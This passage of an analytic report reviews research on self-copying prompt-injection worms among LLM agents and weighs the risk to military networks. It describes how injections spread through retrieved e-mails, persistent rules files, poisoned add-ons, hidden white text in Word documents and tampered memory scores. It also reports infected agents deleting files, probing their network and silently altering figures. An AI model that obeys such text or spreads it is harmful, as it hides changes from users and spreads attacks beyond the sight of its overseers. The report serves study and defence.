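Some evidence suggests that hubs matter for language models too. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used behaviour extracted from four models to simulate 10,000 agents that had settled on a shared word. They then added agents that kept using another word. On the network with the most unevenly distributed connections, the median share of these agents needed to overturn the convention was 3% if they were placed at the hubs,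 16% if placed at random and 35% if placed at the least connected positions. These percentages don't carry over to worms, because adopting a word takes repeated pressure from others, whereas an injection may need only one reading.

In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the spread. The three biggest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. But in smaller groups of 3 to 12, measures of the network's shape barely correlated with how many assistants became infected. Chance encounters probably matter more in groups that small. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fitted a spread model to attacks on five-agent networks arranged as a star, a one-way chain and a fully connected group. The model fit well, but fitting known results is a much easier test than predicting new ones.

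### How the assumptions fail

The simple formula makes four assumptions that will all be false in a military network: all agents are alike, each infection attempt is independent, contact is constant, and the attacker does not adapt.

The formula assumes identical agents. Suppose instead that a given injection infects one third of the agents 60% of the time, and the rest run models that ignore it. The average p is 0.2, and with ten readers each, R is 2, as before. But the outbreak can infect at most a third of the agents, so the formula overstates its final size. Similarly, in Niu and colleagues' experiment, only the two agents with the least reliable private information ever accepted the false claim. But if one command's agents all run the vulnerable model and mostly read each other's output, R inside that command is 6, and the network-wide average badly understates the danger there.

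The value of p also depends on how an instruction is presented, not just on the model. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents a record of half-finished work that already included a prohibited plan. The agents carried out harmful actions in 40–95% of these tests, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks. They also did so more often than when they were asked directly for the same harmful act. The tests measured whether agents adopt such a plan, not whether they pass it on. Even so, measuring p with direct requests could underestimate it for text that looks like a colleague's unfinished work.

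**Independent attempts.** Agents that share a model tend to respond to the same wording in the same way, so treating hops as independent underestimates how often long chains succeed, at least where one model dominates. In the extreme case, where a given injection works on every agent or on none, five hops succeed as often as one, which in the earlier example is 63% of the time rather than 10%. *AgentWorm*'s own relay tests gave success rates of 74–96% per hop, apparently with its most compliant model, which compounds to roughly 22–82% over five hops. A mix of models makes long chains less likely to succeed, because each change of model is another chance to fail. Rewording has the same effect, because a copy that has lost some of its force is less likely to survive the next hop.

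The formula assumes constant contact, but units in the field lose their links to jamming, terrain and movement. This slows an outbreak. *EpidemIQs* (2025), a project in which AI agents carry out epidemic modelling, found that outbreaks were smaller and slower when contacts happened in a particular order than when the same contacts were averaged together. But an injection can persist in a carrier. In one run of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a line of infections stalled for 23 time steps and then resumed, because the poisoned files were still in circulation. Clean-up also can't reach a disconnected unit. The formula therefore overstates how fast a worm would cross a broken network, though possibly not how far it would eventually get.

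Counting only official links can also make c too low. Wu and colleagues found that software for running coding agents in separate containers left the containers on a shared default network, and one container could read a file from another over that network.

The formula takes p as a fixed property of the agents, but an attacker can work to raise it. The search for an effective prompt in *Share-Borne AI Virus* took 4,002 trial jobs against GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of the four models in its main tests. A state could run far more. The Pentagon wants new models soon after their public release, so an enemy could rehearse on the public version, though the military one may have different instructions and safeguards. A p measured with ordinary injections is therefore likely to be too low for an injection that a capable enemy has prepared in advance. Once the text is inside a closed network,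 though, the attacker may not learn which hops failed, and can't improve the wording without that feedback.

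## Experiments on spread through retrieved documents and messages

Only experiments can measure p, the chance that a reader becomes infected and passes on a working copy. Researchers published the first such experiments in 2024 and early 2025, using e-mail assistants, a line of office agents, a simulated town and a simulated chemistry laboratory. All the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the infection rates are now mostly of historical interest, but the evidence on which step of a hop tends to fail remains more relevant.

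### How Morris II moves through a mailbox

Cohen and colleagues designed Morris II for applications that accept input from users, automatically add new material to their databases, exchange messages with other copies of themselves, and use retrieved documents to write those messages. They argue that the e-mail assistants in Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini for Workspace fit this description. To avoid releasing a worm, they tested neither and wrote their own e-mail client instead.

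The attacker only has to send an e-mail containing the self-copying prompt. The recipient's assistant files it in the retrieval database, where it has no effect until it is retrieved. When the recipient later asks the assistant to draft or answer a message, software searches the database for the most similar e-mails. If the attacker's e-mail is among them, it enters the model's context. The model then writes a normal reply, followed by a copy of the prompt and the payload, which in the main tests was a list of private details from the other retrieved e-mails. Once the recipient sends the draft, the next person's assistant files it and the cycle can repeat.

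The worm doesn't control where the e-mail goes, so the private details reach whoever the victim was writing to, and the attacker may never see them. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe this version's aim as embarrassing people. On a military network, the same mechanism could carry details from a restricted file to a colleague who isn't cleared to read them.

A person who read the draft before sending it would probably notice the extra text. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could hide the prompt in invisible characters, but the payload would still be visible. They used no human readers in their tests, and in the test of repeated hops they counted every draft as sent.

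### One infection in five e-mails

The test used a standard research dataset of staff e-mails from Enron, a former American energy company. Cohen and colleagues picked 20 employees at random, gave each a mailbox of 100 real e-mails (half sent, half received), and added one poisoned e-mail to each mailbox. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then wrote 3,000 drafts: 1,000 new e-mails based on a subject line, 1,000 expanded versions of an existing text, and 1,000 replies.

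With 20 retrieved e-mails in the context, the worm's combined success rate for retrieval, exact copying of the prompt, and the payload was around 20% for replies and expansions. The rate was lower for new e-mails, because the poisoned message opened with a paragraph about Enron and the subject lines didn't mention the company. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new client about once every five e-mails.

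That figure depends heavily on the mailbox being small. If software retrieves 20 e-mails out of 100, an average e-mail has a 20% chance of being among them. The worm's result is about what one would expect if retrieval were random and the model copied the prompt every time. In a mailbox of 10,000 e-mails, an average e-mail would be retrieved for only one in 500 drafts. A worm would have to be retrieved far more often than that to spread, so its text would have to be about something the victims often write about.

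Separate tests show that an e-mail's topic strongly affects whether it is retrieved. When the software fetched 70% of the mailbox, it retrieved the poisoned e-mail with the Enron paragraph 77.1% of the time, slightly more often than it would an average message. When a generic note of congratulation replaced that paragraph, it retrieved the e-mail only 19.5% of the time. An enemy writing for a military reader would have some advantage in matching the topic, since it knows the place names and many of the units in the battle it is fighting.

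Retrieval also depends on the embedding algorithm, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that software can compare texts by subject. With 60% of the mailbox fetched, the Enron version came up 57.1% of the time with Google's algorithm, compared with 19.9%, 34.7% and 34.0% for the small, medium and large versions of another algorithm, GTE. So changing the embedding algorithm can alter p a lot even if the model stays the same. The attacker will seldom know which algorithm the victim uses.

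In 2025 Cohen and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the work, which renamed the worm RAGworm and reported that each infected client compromises 20 new clients within the first one to three days. At one infection per five e-mails, each client would have to send about 100 assistant-written e-mails, all to people who use the same kind of assistant and are not yet infected. Some offices might produce that much mail in three days. But the reported rate applies to heavy e-mail users who all have the same kind of assistant, with automatic drafting, and it would be much lower where only some staff use the assistant.

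### Survival over twenty hops

Another test measured how long the prompt survives repeated copying. Cohen and colleagues put the 20 employees in 50 random orders and passed the worm down each line, so that one assistant's draft became the poisoned e-mail in the next assistant's context. They assumed retrieval succeeded at every hop. The prompt and payload both survived more than 90% of the time until the eleventh hop, whether the context held 10 e-mails or 100. By the twentieth hop, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on context size.

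The worm's success rate also depended on the model. With 10 e-mails in the context, it stayed at around 100% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell to 64% by the twentieth hop on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is equivalent to about 98% per hop. In these tests, the models almost always copied the worm once it was in their context, and retrieval was the step most likely to fail. A copy counted only if it was identical to the original, so the scoring may have missed some reworded copies that would also have worked.

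The worm carried out its payload less reliably than it copied itself. When its task was to collect e-mail addresses, Gemini 1.5 Flash invented 26% of the addresses it returned with 10 e-mails in the context, and 37% with 100. It often built a plausible address from the name of a real employee. An attacker who wanted accurate intelligence would have had to check every address.

### Prompt Infection in a line of agents

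Morris II spreads between assistants that belong to different people. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studies agents that work together on a single request. The first agent reads an e-mail, a PDF or a web page, and others, such as a strategist, a summariser, an editor and a writer, refine the result. Only the first agent sees the poisoned document, so the injection has to reach the others through the agents' own messages.

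The prompt has four parts. One makes the agent drop its original task, and another gives it a new one suited to its role and tools. A third is a running note where successive agents collect data, and the last makes the agent pass everything on. In a data theft, the reading agent forwards the prompt, a database agent adds private records to the note, and a coding agent writes a program that sends the records to the attacker. In the other attacks, such as a scam, the final agent leaves out the copy of the prompt and shows the user only the harmful message. This makes the infection harder to notice than Morris II, whose text appears in every e-mail.

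Lee and Tiwari ran the attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 360 pairs of user requests and attack phrases for scams, malware and manipulated content. For comparison, they used a simpler injection that made the first agent give the second an order but did not copy itself. When every agent could see the full message history, the self-copying version had a 13.92% higher success rate on GPT-4o and succeeded about three times as often on GPT-3.5. But for data theft with more than three agents, the simpler injection did better by an average of 8.48%, probably because copying gave each agent one more thing to get wrong.

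In a second arrangement, each agent saw only part of the history. The self-copying attacks succeeded about 20% less often, because one agent that failed to copy the prompt broke the chain. With full sharing, later agents could still find the prompt in the history. Partial sharing reduced the success of the simpler injection far more, and that injection often failed to spread past two agents. Limiting what agents can see is therefore a much better defence against ordinary injections than against self-copying ones, at least on these two models. A shared data layer resembles the full history, because an agent can read the injected text there even if the agents in between never repeated it.

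### The stronger model as carrier

The attacks succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. Lee and Tiwari report that, with self-copying prompts, GPT-4o ignored the injection in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 9%. They describe these figures as shares of all attacks, but the figures come from a breakdown of failures and appear to be shares of failed attacks only. GPT-3.5 more often failed through incompetence, by copying the prompt incompletely, taking no action, or applying the user's request to the attack text as if it were ordinary content.

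A weak model's mistakes thus gave it some accidental protection. GPT-4o recognised attacks better, but when it did follow one, it made fewer errors in copying the prompt and carrying out the task. This matters for the Pentagon's plan to adopt new models within 30 days of release, because a new model may be harder to infect but also copy and carry out the attack more reliably once infected. A test that measures only how often the model refuses would miss the second effect.

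### A town that forgets

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents, all running GPT-4o, that talked in random pairs. They infected one agent at the start by overriding its standing instructions, so this experiment did not test how an outsider would infect the first agent. The infection reached every agent in an average of 4.7 turns in a town of 10, 6.3 in a town of 20 and 10.7 in a town of 50. Five times as many agents took a little over twice as long, which is normal for an infection that grows exponentially at first and slows down as fewer uninfected agents remain. The result therefore need not mean, as Lee and Tiwari suggest, that the infection spreads more efficiently in larger populations.

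Each agent retrieved only three memories at a time. Software chose them by relevance, by how recently the agent had used them, and by an importance score from 1 to 10 that a language model assigned. GPT-4o gave the infection prompt an average importance of 1.94, so agents retrieved other memories instead, and the infection died out after three turns. Lee and Tiwari then added a line to the prompt aimed at the scoring model, which raised the average to 10. Each retrieval also made the memory count as recent, and so more likely to be retrieved again. The figures for full infection all come from this second version.

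As with Morris II, the infection depended on retrieval. In the town, forgetting alone ended the outbreak, without any clean-up, until the attackers tampered with the scoring. Designers of a military data store could make such tampering harder by using ordinary software to rank entries by details such as time and sending unit. An attacker would then have to fake those details or choose a topic that people look up often.

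### A simulated laboratory

In the town and mailbox experiments, infected agents mostly reproduced a fixed text. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, studied what happens when agents pass on a malicious instruction in their own words. They simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents, including a manager called Atlas and a robot engineer called Deng. After the agents had processed two normal work messages, one of the other five received an instruction intended to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. The researchers excluded Deng as a starting point because it would probably have obeyed without telling the other agents, and Atlas because of its authority.

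The experiment used 12 versions of the instruction, three times each, on five OpenAI models. Without defences, 42 of the 180 runs (23%) ended in an explosion. Out of 36 runs per model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo had five explosions each, two versions of GPT-4o had seven each, and GPT-4o mini had 18. With so few runs, the difference between five and seven means little, but GPT-4o mini was clearly the most vulnerable. It is a small model, so these results don't support a rule that stronger models are more dangerous carriers.

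The 23% figure counts explosions rather than infections, so it probably understates how often the instruction spread. Several agents could accept the instruction and pass it on without anyone operating the robot.

In one undefended run, an agent called Faraday told its colleague Curie to drop other work for an urgent job. Curie passed this to Atlas, the manager, and Atlas told Deng to prepare the robot. Because the instruction came to Deng from the manager, it looked like a legitimate order, and Deng was the agent that could act on it. A headquarters agent that turns subordinate units' reports into tasks could make a malicious instruction look legitimate in the same way.

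Peigné and colleagues note that the instruction spread mostly as new variants, with few exact copies. Paraphrasing therefore did not reliably stop the spread, though it sometimes weakened the instruction. In a run with defended agents, for example, an agent named Atlas received an emergency instruction to mix three chemicals. It passed on a warning that named two of them but left out the order to mix them.

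### What later experiments changed

These early tests showed that agents can spread an instruction through their ordinary functions, without any break-in. The tests used applications the researchers had built or configured for the purpose. No security staff were looking for the infection, and no real work depended on the network. Zha and Wang treat Morris II and *Prompt Infection* as forerunners of their own work, which moved to agent frameworks that people already use and to text that persists in files. *AgentWorm* made a similar move with OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active instances.

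Newer models can also be infected. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the server-assisted attacks on groups of 30 assistants infected 90–100% of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 77–97% with Kimi-K2.6 and 60–80% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Unlike in Lee and Tiwari's town, infections grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two time steps, apparently because the spread was limited by how often assistants exchanged files. On a network like that, how often agents sent reports would limit the worm more than the models' resistance would.

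Results from one design are still hard to apply to another. *Architecture matters for multi agent security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests in which researchers varied the roles, connections and memory of agent teams across six models. The same model could go from refusing a harmful task to carrying it out when only the team's design changed, and the layout that was safest in one setting was the riskiest in another. The tests covered misuse, where the harmful request comes from the user, so they are only indirect evidence about injections. Still, they are a good reason not to treat the chemistry laboratory's 23% as an estimate for a planning staff.

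Later work also suggests that ordinary messages spread these prompts less effectively than the Morris II results implied. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), the most successful texts kept a steady infection rate from hop to hop, mostly because agents copied them word for word. But agents often overlooked or dismissed the request to spread a text if it was not in their standing instructions. They were much more susceptible if they could edit a file that software loads into those instructions each time the agent starts.

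## Experiments on spread through agents' files and memory

An e-mail assistant processes a poisoned message only when a search retrieves it. Many newer agents also keep files that software loads into their context every time they start, whatever the task. An injection in one of these files comes back after every restart without needing to be retrieved by a search.

### Text that returns after a restart

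Each agent on OpenClaw, the platform that *AgentWorm* attacked, has a folder of plain text files. One describes its personality, another sets its working rules, and others hold what it has learned. At the start of every session, the software adds these files to the agent's standing instructions without checking who wrote what. The agent can edit the files, so if a message gets it to add a line to its rules, that line becomes an instruction for every later session.

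The researchers ran an unmodified release of OpenClaw on an isolated testbed. They infected one agent by hand and let it talk to a clean one for up to eight turns, with up to three attempts. They counted a trial as a success only if the clean agent wrote the injected text into its rules file, ran the payload after a restart, and then included the text in its answer to a routine message. Of 2,250 trials, 63% met all three conditions. Only separate relay tests checked whether such an answer would infect a third agent.

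In another 90 trials, the researchers restarted each infected agent five times. The text was still in the file in all 90 trials, and the payload ran on average after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on how the text had arrived. These trials apparently all used MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models in the study. A more cautious model might have deleted the text, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in another experiment.

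That experiment comes from *Mind Viruses*, an August 2026 paper by researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL. The paper also measured how much the choice of file affects the spread. An infected agent and a clean one get ten turns each to exchange messages. Software then wipes the conversation, leaving only the files. Each newly infected agent goes on to meet another clean one. Agents that had saved the text in the file that feeds their standing instructions infected their next partner 55% of the time. The rate was 17% for agents that had saved it in some other file, mostly because they never tried to pass it on after the wipe.

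Files also let an infection act when nobody is talking to the agent. Zha and Wang studied three open-source frameworks in which software wakes the agent at set intervals to check a list of pending work. Text in that list reaches the model at the next wake-up, and the agent may then post a message that other agents read. On each framework, one message from an ordinary account started a chain of three infections with no further human action. This is the only one of these experiments in which an outsider, rather than the researchers themselves, infected the first agent.

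Zha and Wang also wrote a program that reads a framework's source code and finds the places where saved text can get back into a model's context. It found 31 such carriers, 26 that enter as part of the current request and five that enter as part of the standing instructions. They report that models obeyed text in the request more often. *Mind Viruses* found that the standing instructions were the best place for the text, but it compares a file that software loads automatically with files that the agent has to open itself, while Zha and Wang mostly compare carriers that software loads. Both results fit the idea that text is most dangerous when it reaches the model without the agent choosing to read it.

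Public accounts of Maven and Agent Network don't mention editable instruction files. If the agents on those systems have none, most of the infection rates in *AgentWorm* and *Mind Viruses* are higher than those agents' rates would be.

### Add-ons, web pages and messages

*AgentWorm* compared three routes into the rules file. The infected agent could recommend an add-on package from OpenClaw's public marketplace, share a link to a web page, or send the text in a message. The table gives the percentage of trials that succeeded.

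| Model | Add-on | Web page | Message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91 | 66 | 96 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89 | 73 | 71 | 78 |
| GLM-5 | 90 | 39 | 39 | 56 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 87 | 42 | 39 | 56 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 53 | 37 | 31 | 40 |
| All models | 82 | 51 | 55 | 63 |

Three of the models followed attacks in add-on packages far more often than attacks in messages or web pages. GLM-5 followed 90% of the attacks that came in a package and 39% of those that came from another agent. Setup instructions in a package look like part of the installation, which may be why the models usually followed them. The 82% could be too high, because the researchers list "pre-installed skill packages" among the parts of the test that they scripted. The figure may therefore leave out the chance that an agent declines to install the package.

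Armed forces don't use a public marketplace for agent tools, but units are already building their own on Maven. If units start sharing these tools, a poisoned one could reach many agents that would have ignored the same instructions in a message.

Repeated attempts made the attack more likely to succeed. It succeeded against DeepSeek-V3.2 54% of the time on the first attempt and 78% of the time within three attempts. For Kimi-K2.5, the rates were 22% and 40%. A test that exposes each agent to a text only once will therefore make the agents look safer than they would be on a network where the same text appears repeatedly.

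The three payloads collected information about the machine, wasted its processing power, or fetched further orders from a web address. Across all models, they succeeded 69%, 62% and 57% of the time. With GLM-5 and a direct message, the rates ranged from 62% for collecting information down to 16% for fetching orders. Each of those two figures comes from 50 trials, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. These results don't support *AgentWorm*'s claim of "strict payload independence", which means that success depended on the route and not on what the text asked for.

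The researchers then tried the attack on Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework. Hermes scans add-ons for dangerous commands and loads only a short description of each one at start-up. Its scanner blocked the attack's original add-ons every time. After the researchers rewrote them, the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with MiniMax-M2.5, compared with 91% for add-ons on OpenClaw. So the weakness is not unique to OpenClaw, but people had to redesign the attack before it worked on Hermes.

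Zha and Wang report a stronger result, in which an infected agent on one framework posted to a shared channel and an agent on a different framework picked up the text. The chain reached three agents without any adaptation to the platforms. This matters for Agent Network, which is supposed to join agents from different makers. But Zha and Wang show their results as ticks in a table and don't say how many attempts they made, so readers know that a cross-platform chain is possible but not how often one works.

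Zha and Wang also withhold the names and versions of the three frameworks, the exact carriers and the wording of the texts because the frameworks' developers were still working on fixes, which is normal practice. Less usually, they report the difference between request carriers and standing instructions only as "High" and "Lower", and promise measurements in a later version. They write that a whole network could be compromised within minutes if agents wake up often, but they publish no measured times.

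### Beliefs in a team of coding agents

*Mind Viruses* also tested a team of six coding agents that shared a folder and a queue of programming tasks. Each agent had 30 turns. The researchers infected one agent through its standing instructions and removed all its tools except direct messages, so it could influence the others only by writing to them. The infected agent had to spread one of four beliefs. Two were mostly harmless (that whales deserve protection, and that the welfare of AI systems matters) and two were harmful (that one country should dominate the world, and that AI systems should dominate humans).

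The researchers searched for wording that spread by having a language model write variants of a text, testing them on agents, keeping the best and repeating the process. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents began to plan a program for translating whale calls. In a run with Gemini 3 Flash, agents dropped their work to pursue "machine sovereignty" and probed the network they were running on, although they went that far in only one of 20 trials.

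At the end of a run, software warned each agent that it was about to lose its context and let it write a last note in its memory file. A language model then scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, for clear advocacy of the belief, counted as infection. This is a strict test of whether the agent adopted the belief, but it doesn't measure whether the agent passed it on, so an agent that forwarded the text and recorded nothing would count as uninfected. DeepSeek V3.2 seemed unaffected by the AI welfare text because it failed to write to its memory, which the researchers attributed mainly to limited ability.

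In most runs the infected agent could message all five others. In some it could message only one, which could then message the rest. Far fewer agents adopted the belief in this second arrangement, though the agent in the middle sometimes spread it to the others. A single agent that handles all text between a unit and its headquarters might slow a worm in the same way. But the researchers had selected their texts for success in the fully connected team, not for getting through a single agent. When they later selected texts that could make two hops in the chain experiment, some kept spreading for ten.

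### Why harmful texts spread less well

Harmful beliefs spread less well than harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted the cause of whales but never that of AI dominance, while Gemini 3 Flash adopted both. The likely reason is that companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a harmful text has to get past this safety training in each new agent. *Mind Viruses* notes that any improvement in this training will also make harmful worms less dangerous.

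That protection was only partial for Haiku in the chain experiment, where the researchers replaced beliefs with actions: saving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, secretly marking programmers' files, deleting files from a user's home folder, and running an installation script from an unknown source. They found texts that spread all four through Haiku. The deletion text described the files as rubbish that an earlier user had left on a shared computer. Haiku would delete files described this way, although it would not argue for AI dominance. The training still made the attack harder, since the usual search found no working deletion text and the researchers had to use another method. A text for leaking secrets failed on Haiku.

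An enemy's payload on a military network could easily look like routine work, such as a request to lower the priority of reports from one sector. Safety training gives a model little reason to refuse that request, and an agent that suggests targets can't treat every mention of a strike as a warning sign.

### Idle and busy agents

In the chain experiment, an explicit warning stopped the spread almost completely. Apart from that, the agents' assigned work was one of the factors that mattered most. Agents with empty standing instructions were the easiest to infect. Agents with programming tasks were harder, mostly because an infected agent would resume its unfinished project and not pass the text along, rather than because it recognized the text as an attack. Giving agents a strong personality offered no such protection. For example, an agent instructed to talk like a pirate accepted the text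 in character.

Military agents will usually have work to do, so this is somewhat reassuring. But a worm can also spread through that work. The text in *AgentWorm* told the agent to attach a copy of that text to its ordinary replies.

Other traffic also hinders spread. *Mind Viruses* tested this in a small imitation of a social network, where agents had to spread the text through public posts, among many unrelated ones. The paper's usual method found no text that spread. The agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and reposted text got lost among the other posts. Text spread moderately on Gemini 3 Flash, but only when the researchers added ordinary malware that overwrote the agent's instruction file. *AgentWorm* also says that busy channels and watchful humans would make its worm slower and less successful outside the laboratory.

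### Do stronger models resist better?

*Mind Viruses* concludes that more capable models tend to resist self-copying prompts better, with exceptions. Those exceptions are important enough that a model's capability is not a reliable guide to its resistance.

In the coding team, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 all rejected AI dominance, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B could all be infected with it. Haiku is Anthropic's small model, so its resistance probably comes more from its training than from its ability. In the chain experiment with actions, Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune. Even when the researchers put the text into its instructions, it removed the text and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but less so when its standing instructions were empty. GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI dominance in the coding team, was about as easy to infect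 as Haiku.

The payload and the set-up both differed between GPT-5.4's two tests, so the results don't quite contradict each other, but they show that a model can pass one test of this kind and fail another. The comparison also makes some models look more resistant than they are, because the researchers developed their texts on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash and then tried them on the others. Sonnet 4.6 is again the exception, because the researchers tried to develop texts against it directly and failed even with harmless actions.

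Zha and Wang conclude the opposite, that the weakness lies in how developers build agents and hardly depends on the model. Their evidence is that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both obeyed 100% of the time. But both are small models from 2025 or earlier, and the paper doesn't give the number of trials. In *AgentWorm*, results on the same platform with the same attacks ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5, which is much better evidence that the model makes a big difference.

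That range understates how often the text spread. Kimi-K2.5 wrote the text into its rules in 65% of trials and later passed it on in 55%, but it often refused to run the payload, which lowered its score to 40%. *AgentWorm* calls agents that carry the text without running the payload "asymptomatic carriers".

The most resistant model in any of the experiments came from Anthropic, the supplier that the Pentagon is moving away from. Models from OpenAI and Google, which have both agreed to provide models for classified networks, had mixed results in *Mind Viruses*.

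### What survives retelling

*AgentWorm* tracked 30 relay chains for each route, for up to five hops. The text travelled 4.8 hops on average through add-ons and 4.1 through web pages, but only 3.0 through direct messages. Agents wrote the direct messages themselves, and the wording weakened as it was passed on. An order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a colleague, and the directions for changing the rules file grew vague. Add-ons and web pages avoided this because every victim read the original.

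On a closed military network, a poisoned document in a shared store could serve the same purpose as the web page, provided infected agents direct others to it and don't rewrite it.

*Mind Viruses* found a different kind of decay, in which some texts kept spreading as well as before but lost their content over chains of up to ten hops. One text that had promoted American dominance ended up as a note about the agents' dependence on Linux, their operating system. The belief changed partly because it got mixed up with the agents' default instructions about being helpful, and partly because each agent retold it in a form that it found more acceptable. An attacker would count this as a failure, but it is still a nuisance for the defender because agents keep passing on and storing a text that no longer does anything.

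The researchers' selection process arrived at a demand for word-for-word copying, which kept infection rates steady. *AgentWorm*'s infected agents also had instructions to check the new copy word by word, but their text still faded, so such instructions don't reliably prevent fading. The two experiments used different models, which may explain some of the difference.

Zha and Wang searched for wording that survives summaries. One language model proposed texts, another summarised or paraphrased them, and a third judged whether the result would still make an agent save the text and pass it on. They report that the selected texts kept more of the meaning needed for this than ordinary texts did, though exact words still tended to disappear. They publish no rates, so we can't tell how many summaries such a text would survive.

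### Reading, writing and permissions

Zha and Wang's experiments only indirectly support their claim that reading can be more dangerous than writing. On one framework, they disabled permissions one at a time. When agents could not send messages, the text stayed in the infected agent's files but did not spread. When agents could not write files, the text spread but did not last. No test disabled reading, so the paper does not compare the two. A persistent worm needs both reading and writing, and the claim is more useful as a reminder to defenders who monitor only what agents write.

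Another of their tests is more directly relevant to command networks. An infected agent that could do little more than handle files and send messages passed the text to an agent that could run programs. The attacker did not have to reach this second agent directly, and it carried out the attacker's orders with its own, wider permissions.

*Mind Viruses* describes the present danger as limited, partly because an intruder who takes over one agent in today's teams of coding agents usually gets the whole shared machine and doesn't need a worm. It adds that this changes where only some agents have special permissions and an outsider can reach them only through other agents. Military networks restrict access this way on purpose, so a worm would be more useful against them than against a software company's coding agents.

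### A bias without a visible instruction

All these texts tell the agent explicitly what to do. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a bias can spread when no message mentions it. The test relied on odd associations inside language models. For example, when Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, is told to love the number 613, it becomes more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal, for reasons nobody fully understands.

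For each of ten animals, the researchers tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers and picked the ten with the strongest effect. They told the first of six agents to love one of these numbers and get everyone else to mention it, and each agent then wrote to the next. They excluded the few conversations that mentioned the animal. Averaged over the ten lion numbers, the first agent named the lion 427 times as often as normal and the sixth 3.1 times as often.

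Much of that did not depend on which number was chosen, because enthusiastic talk about any number changed the answers. Compared with random numbers, the chosen ones made the first agent about 20 times as likely to name the lion and the sixth agent about twice as likely. By the sixth agent, the difference from random numbers was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals.

In a second experiment, with three agents, Weckbecker and colleagues used numbers that made the model slightly more or less truthful on a standard set of questions. Accuracy differed between the two kinds of number by 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. Talking about numbers at all lowered accuracy more, from 78.7% to between 71% and 74% with either kind. The preprint of *Thought Virus* has "viral misalignment" in its subtitle, but the version listed by ICML, a machine-learning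 conference, refers only to "spreading subliminal biases", which fits the results better.

A filter that looks for lions or malicious orders would miss the bias, but anyone who read the messages would see agent after agent enthusing about 613. The association differs from model to model, so an agent running another model might repeat the number without picking up the bias. Because the agents kept no files, the experiment can't show whether the bias would survive a restart.

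## What has been observed in commercial products and public agent networks

Every infection of an AI agent described so far happened on a testbed built by researchers. Evidence from outside the laboratory is much more limited. In July 2026 a researcher published a self-copying instruction that worked in Microsoft's Copilot for Word, a commercial product that companies use every day. This was a demonstration, with no known victims. On Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents, researchers found several real attempts to spread such text. Neither case was an outbreak, in which the text passes through a series of victims who never agreed to take part.

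### A worm in Copilot for Word

Copilot for Word drafts and edits documents using source files that the user attaches or that it finds itself. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, hid instructions from readers of a market analysis by writing them in white, eight-point text on a white page. Word strips out colour and font size before it sends text to the language model, so Copilot received the instructions as ordinary text.

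The instructions had two parts, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026). The first was to halve every financial figure in the report Copilot was writing. The second was to copy the instructions into the new report and hide them there, and it was worded as a rule about tracking sources and keeping the document readable. Copilot did both without telling the user.

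Måløy then removed the original file, attached only the infected first-quarter report, and had Copilot draft the report for the second quarter. Copilot halved the figures and added the hidden instructions again. The instructions had now spread a second time, from a document that Copilot itself had written. Anyone investigating the wrong figures would find only an ordinary internal report among the sources.

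The victim doesn't have to choose the poisoned file. In one test, Copilot searched the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage, for quarterly report material. It found and used the poisoned market analysis, which was outside the folder that held the other sources. The search software still had to identify the file as relevant, and this retrieval step was also the one most likely to fail for Morris II.

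Press accounts differ on whether the worm can spread by itself. Joos (2026) writes in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* that it can, but The Hacker News writes that it can't, because each hop needs someone to draft or edit with Copilot while an infected file is in the model's context. The attacker doesn't have to do anything after sharing the first document, so this is an injection worm, but it spreads only as fast as people write documents.

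How far the injected prompt spreads depends on how often people reuse an infected file. A template that a whole department uses could infect dozens of documents. Military staffs also build new orders and situation reports from old ones. If they used an assistant with this weakness, the most reused documents would need protection first.

Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March, so there is little doubt that the attack worked. The press accounts describe successful runs but not the number of attempts, so they give no estimate of p, the chance of infection at each hop. Måløy withheld the exact wording, which is responsible but makes his result hard for others to repeat. His disclosure reports no use of the technique by real attackers.

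The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls Måløy's worm the first hidden white-on-white prompt he has seen that deliberately copies itself. Morris II copied itself two years earlier, but it ran in an e-mail client that its creators had written, while Måløy's worm ran in a commercial product. Microsoft has sold more than 30 million Copilot seats, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, though some of those users may not have had the features that Måløy tested.

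### Two fixes in 144 days

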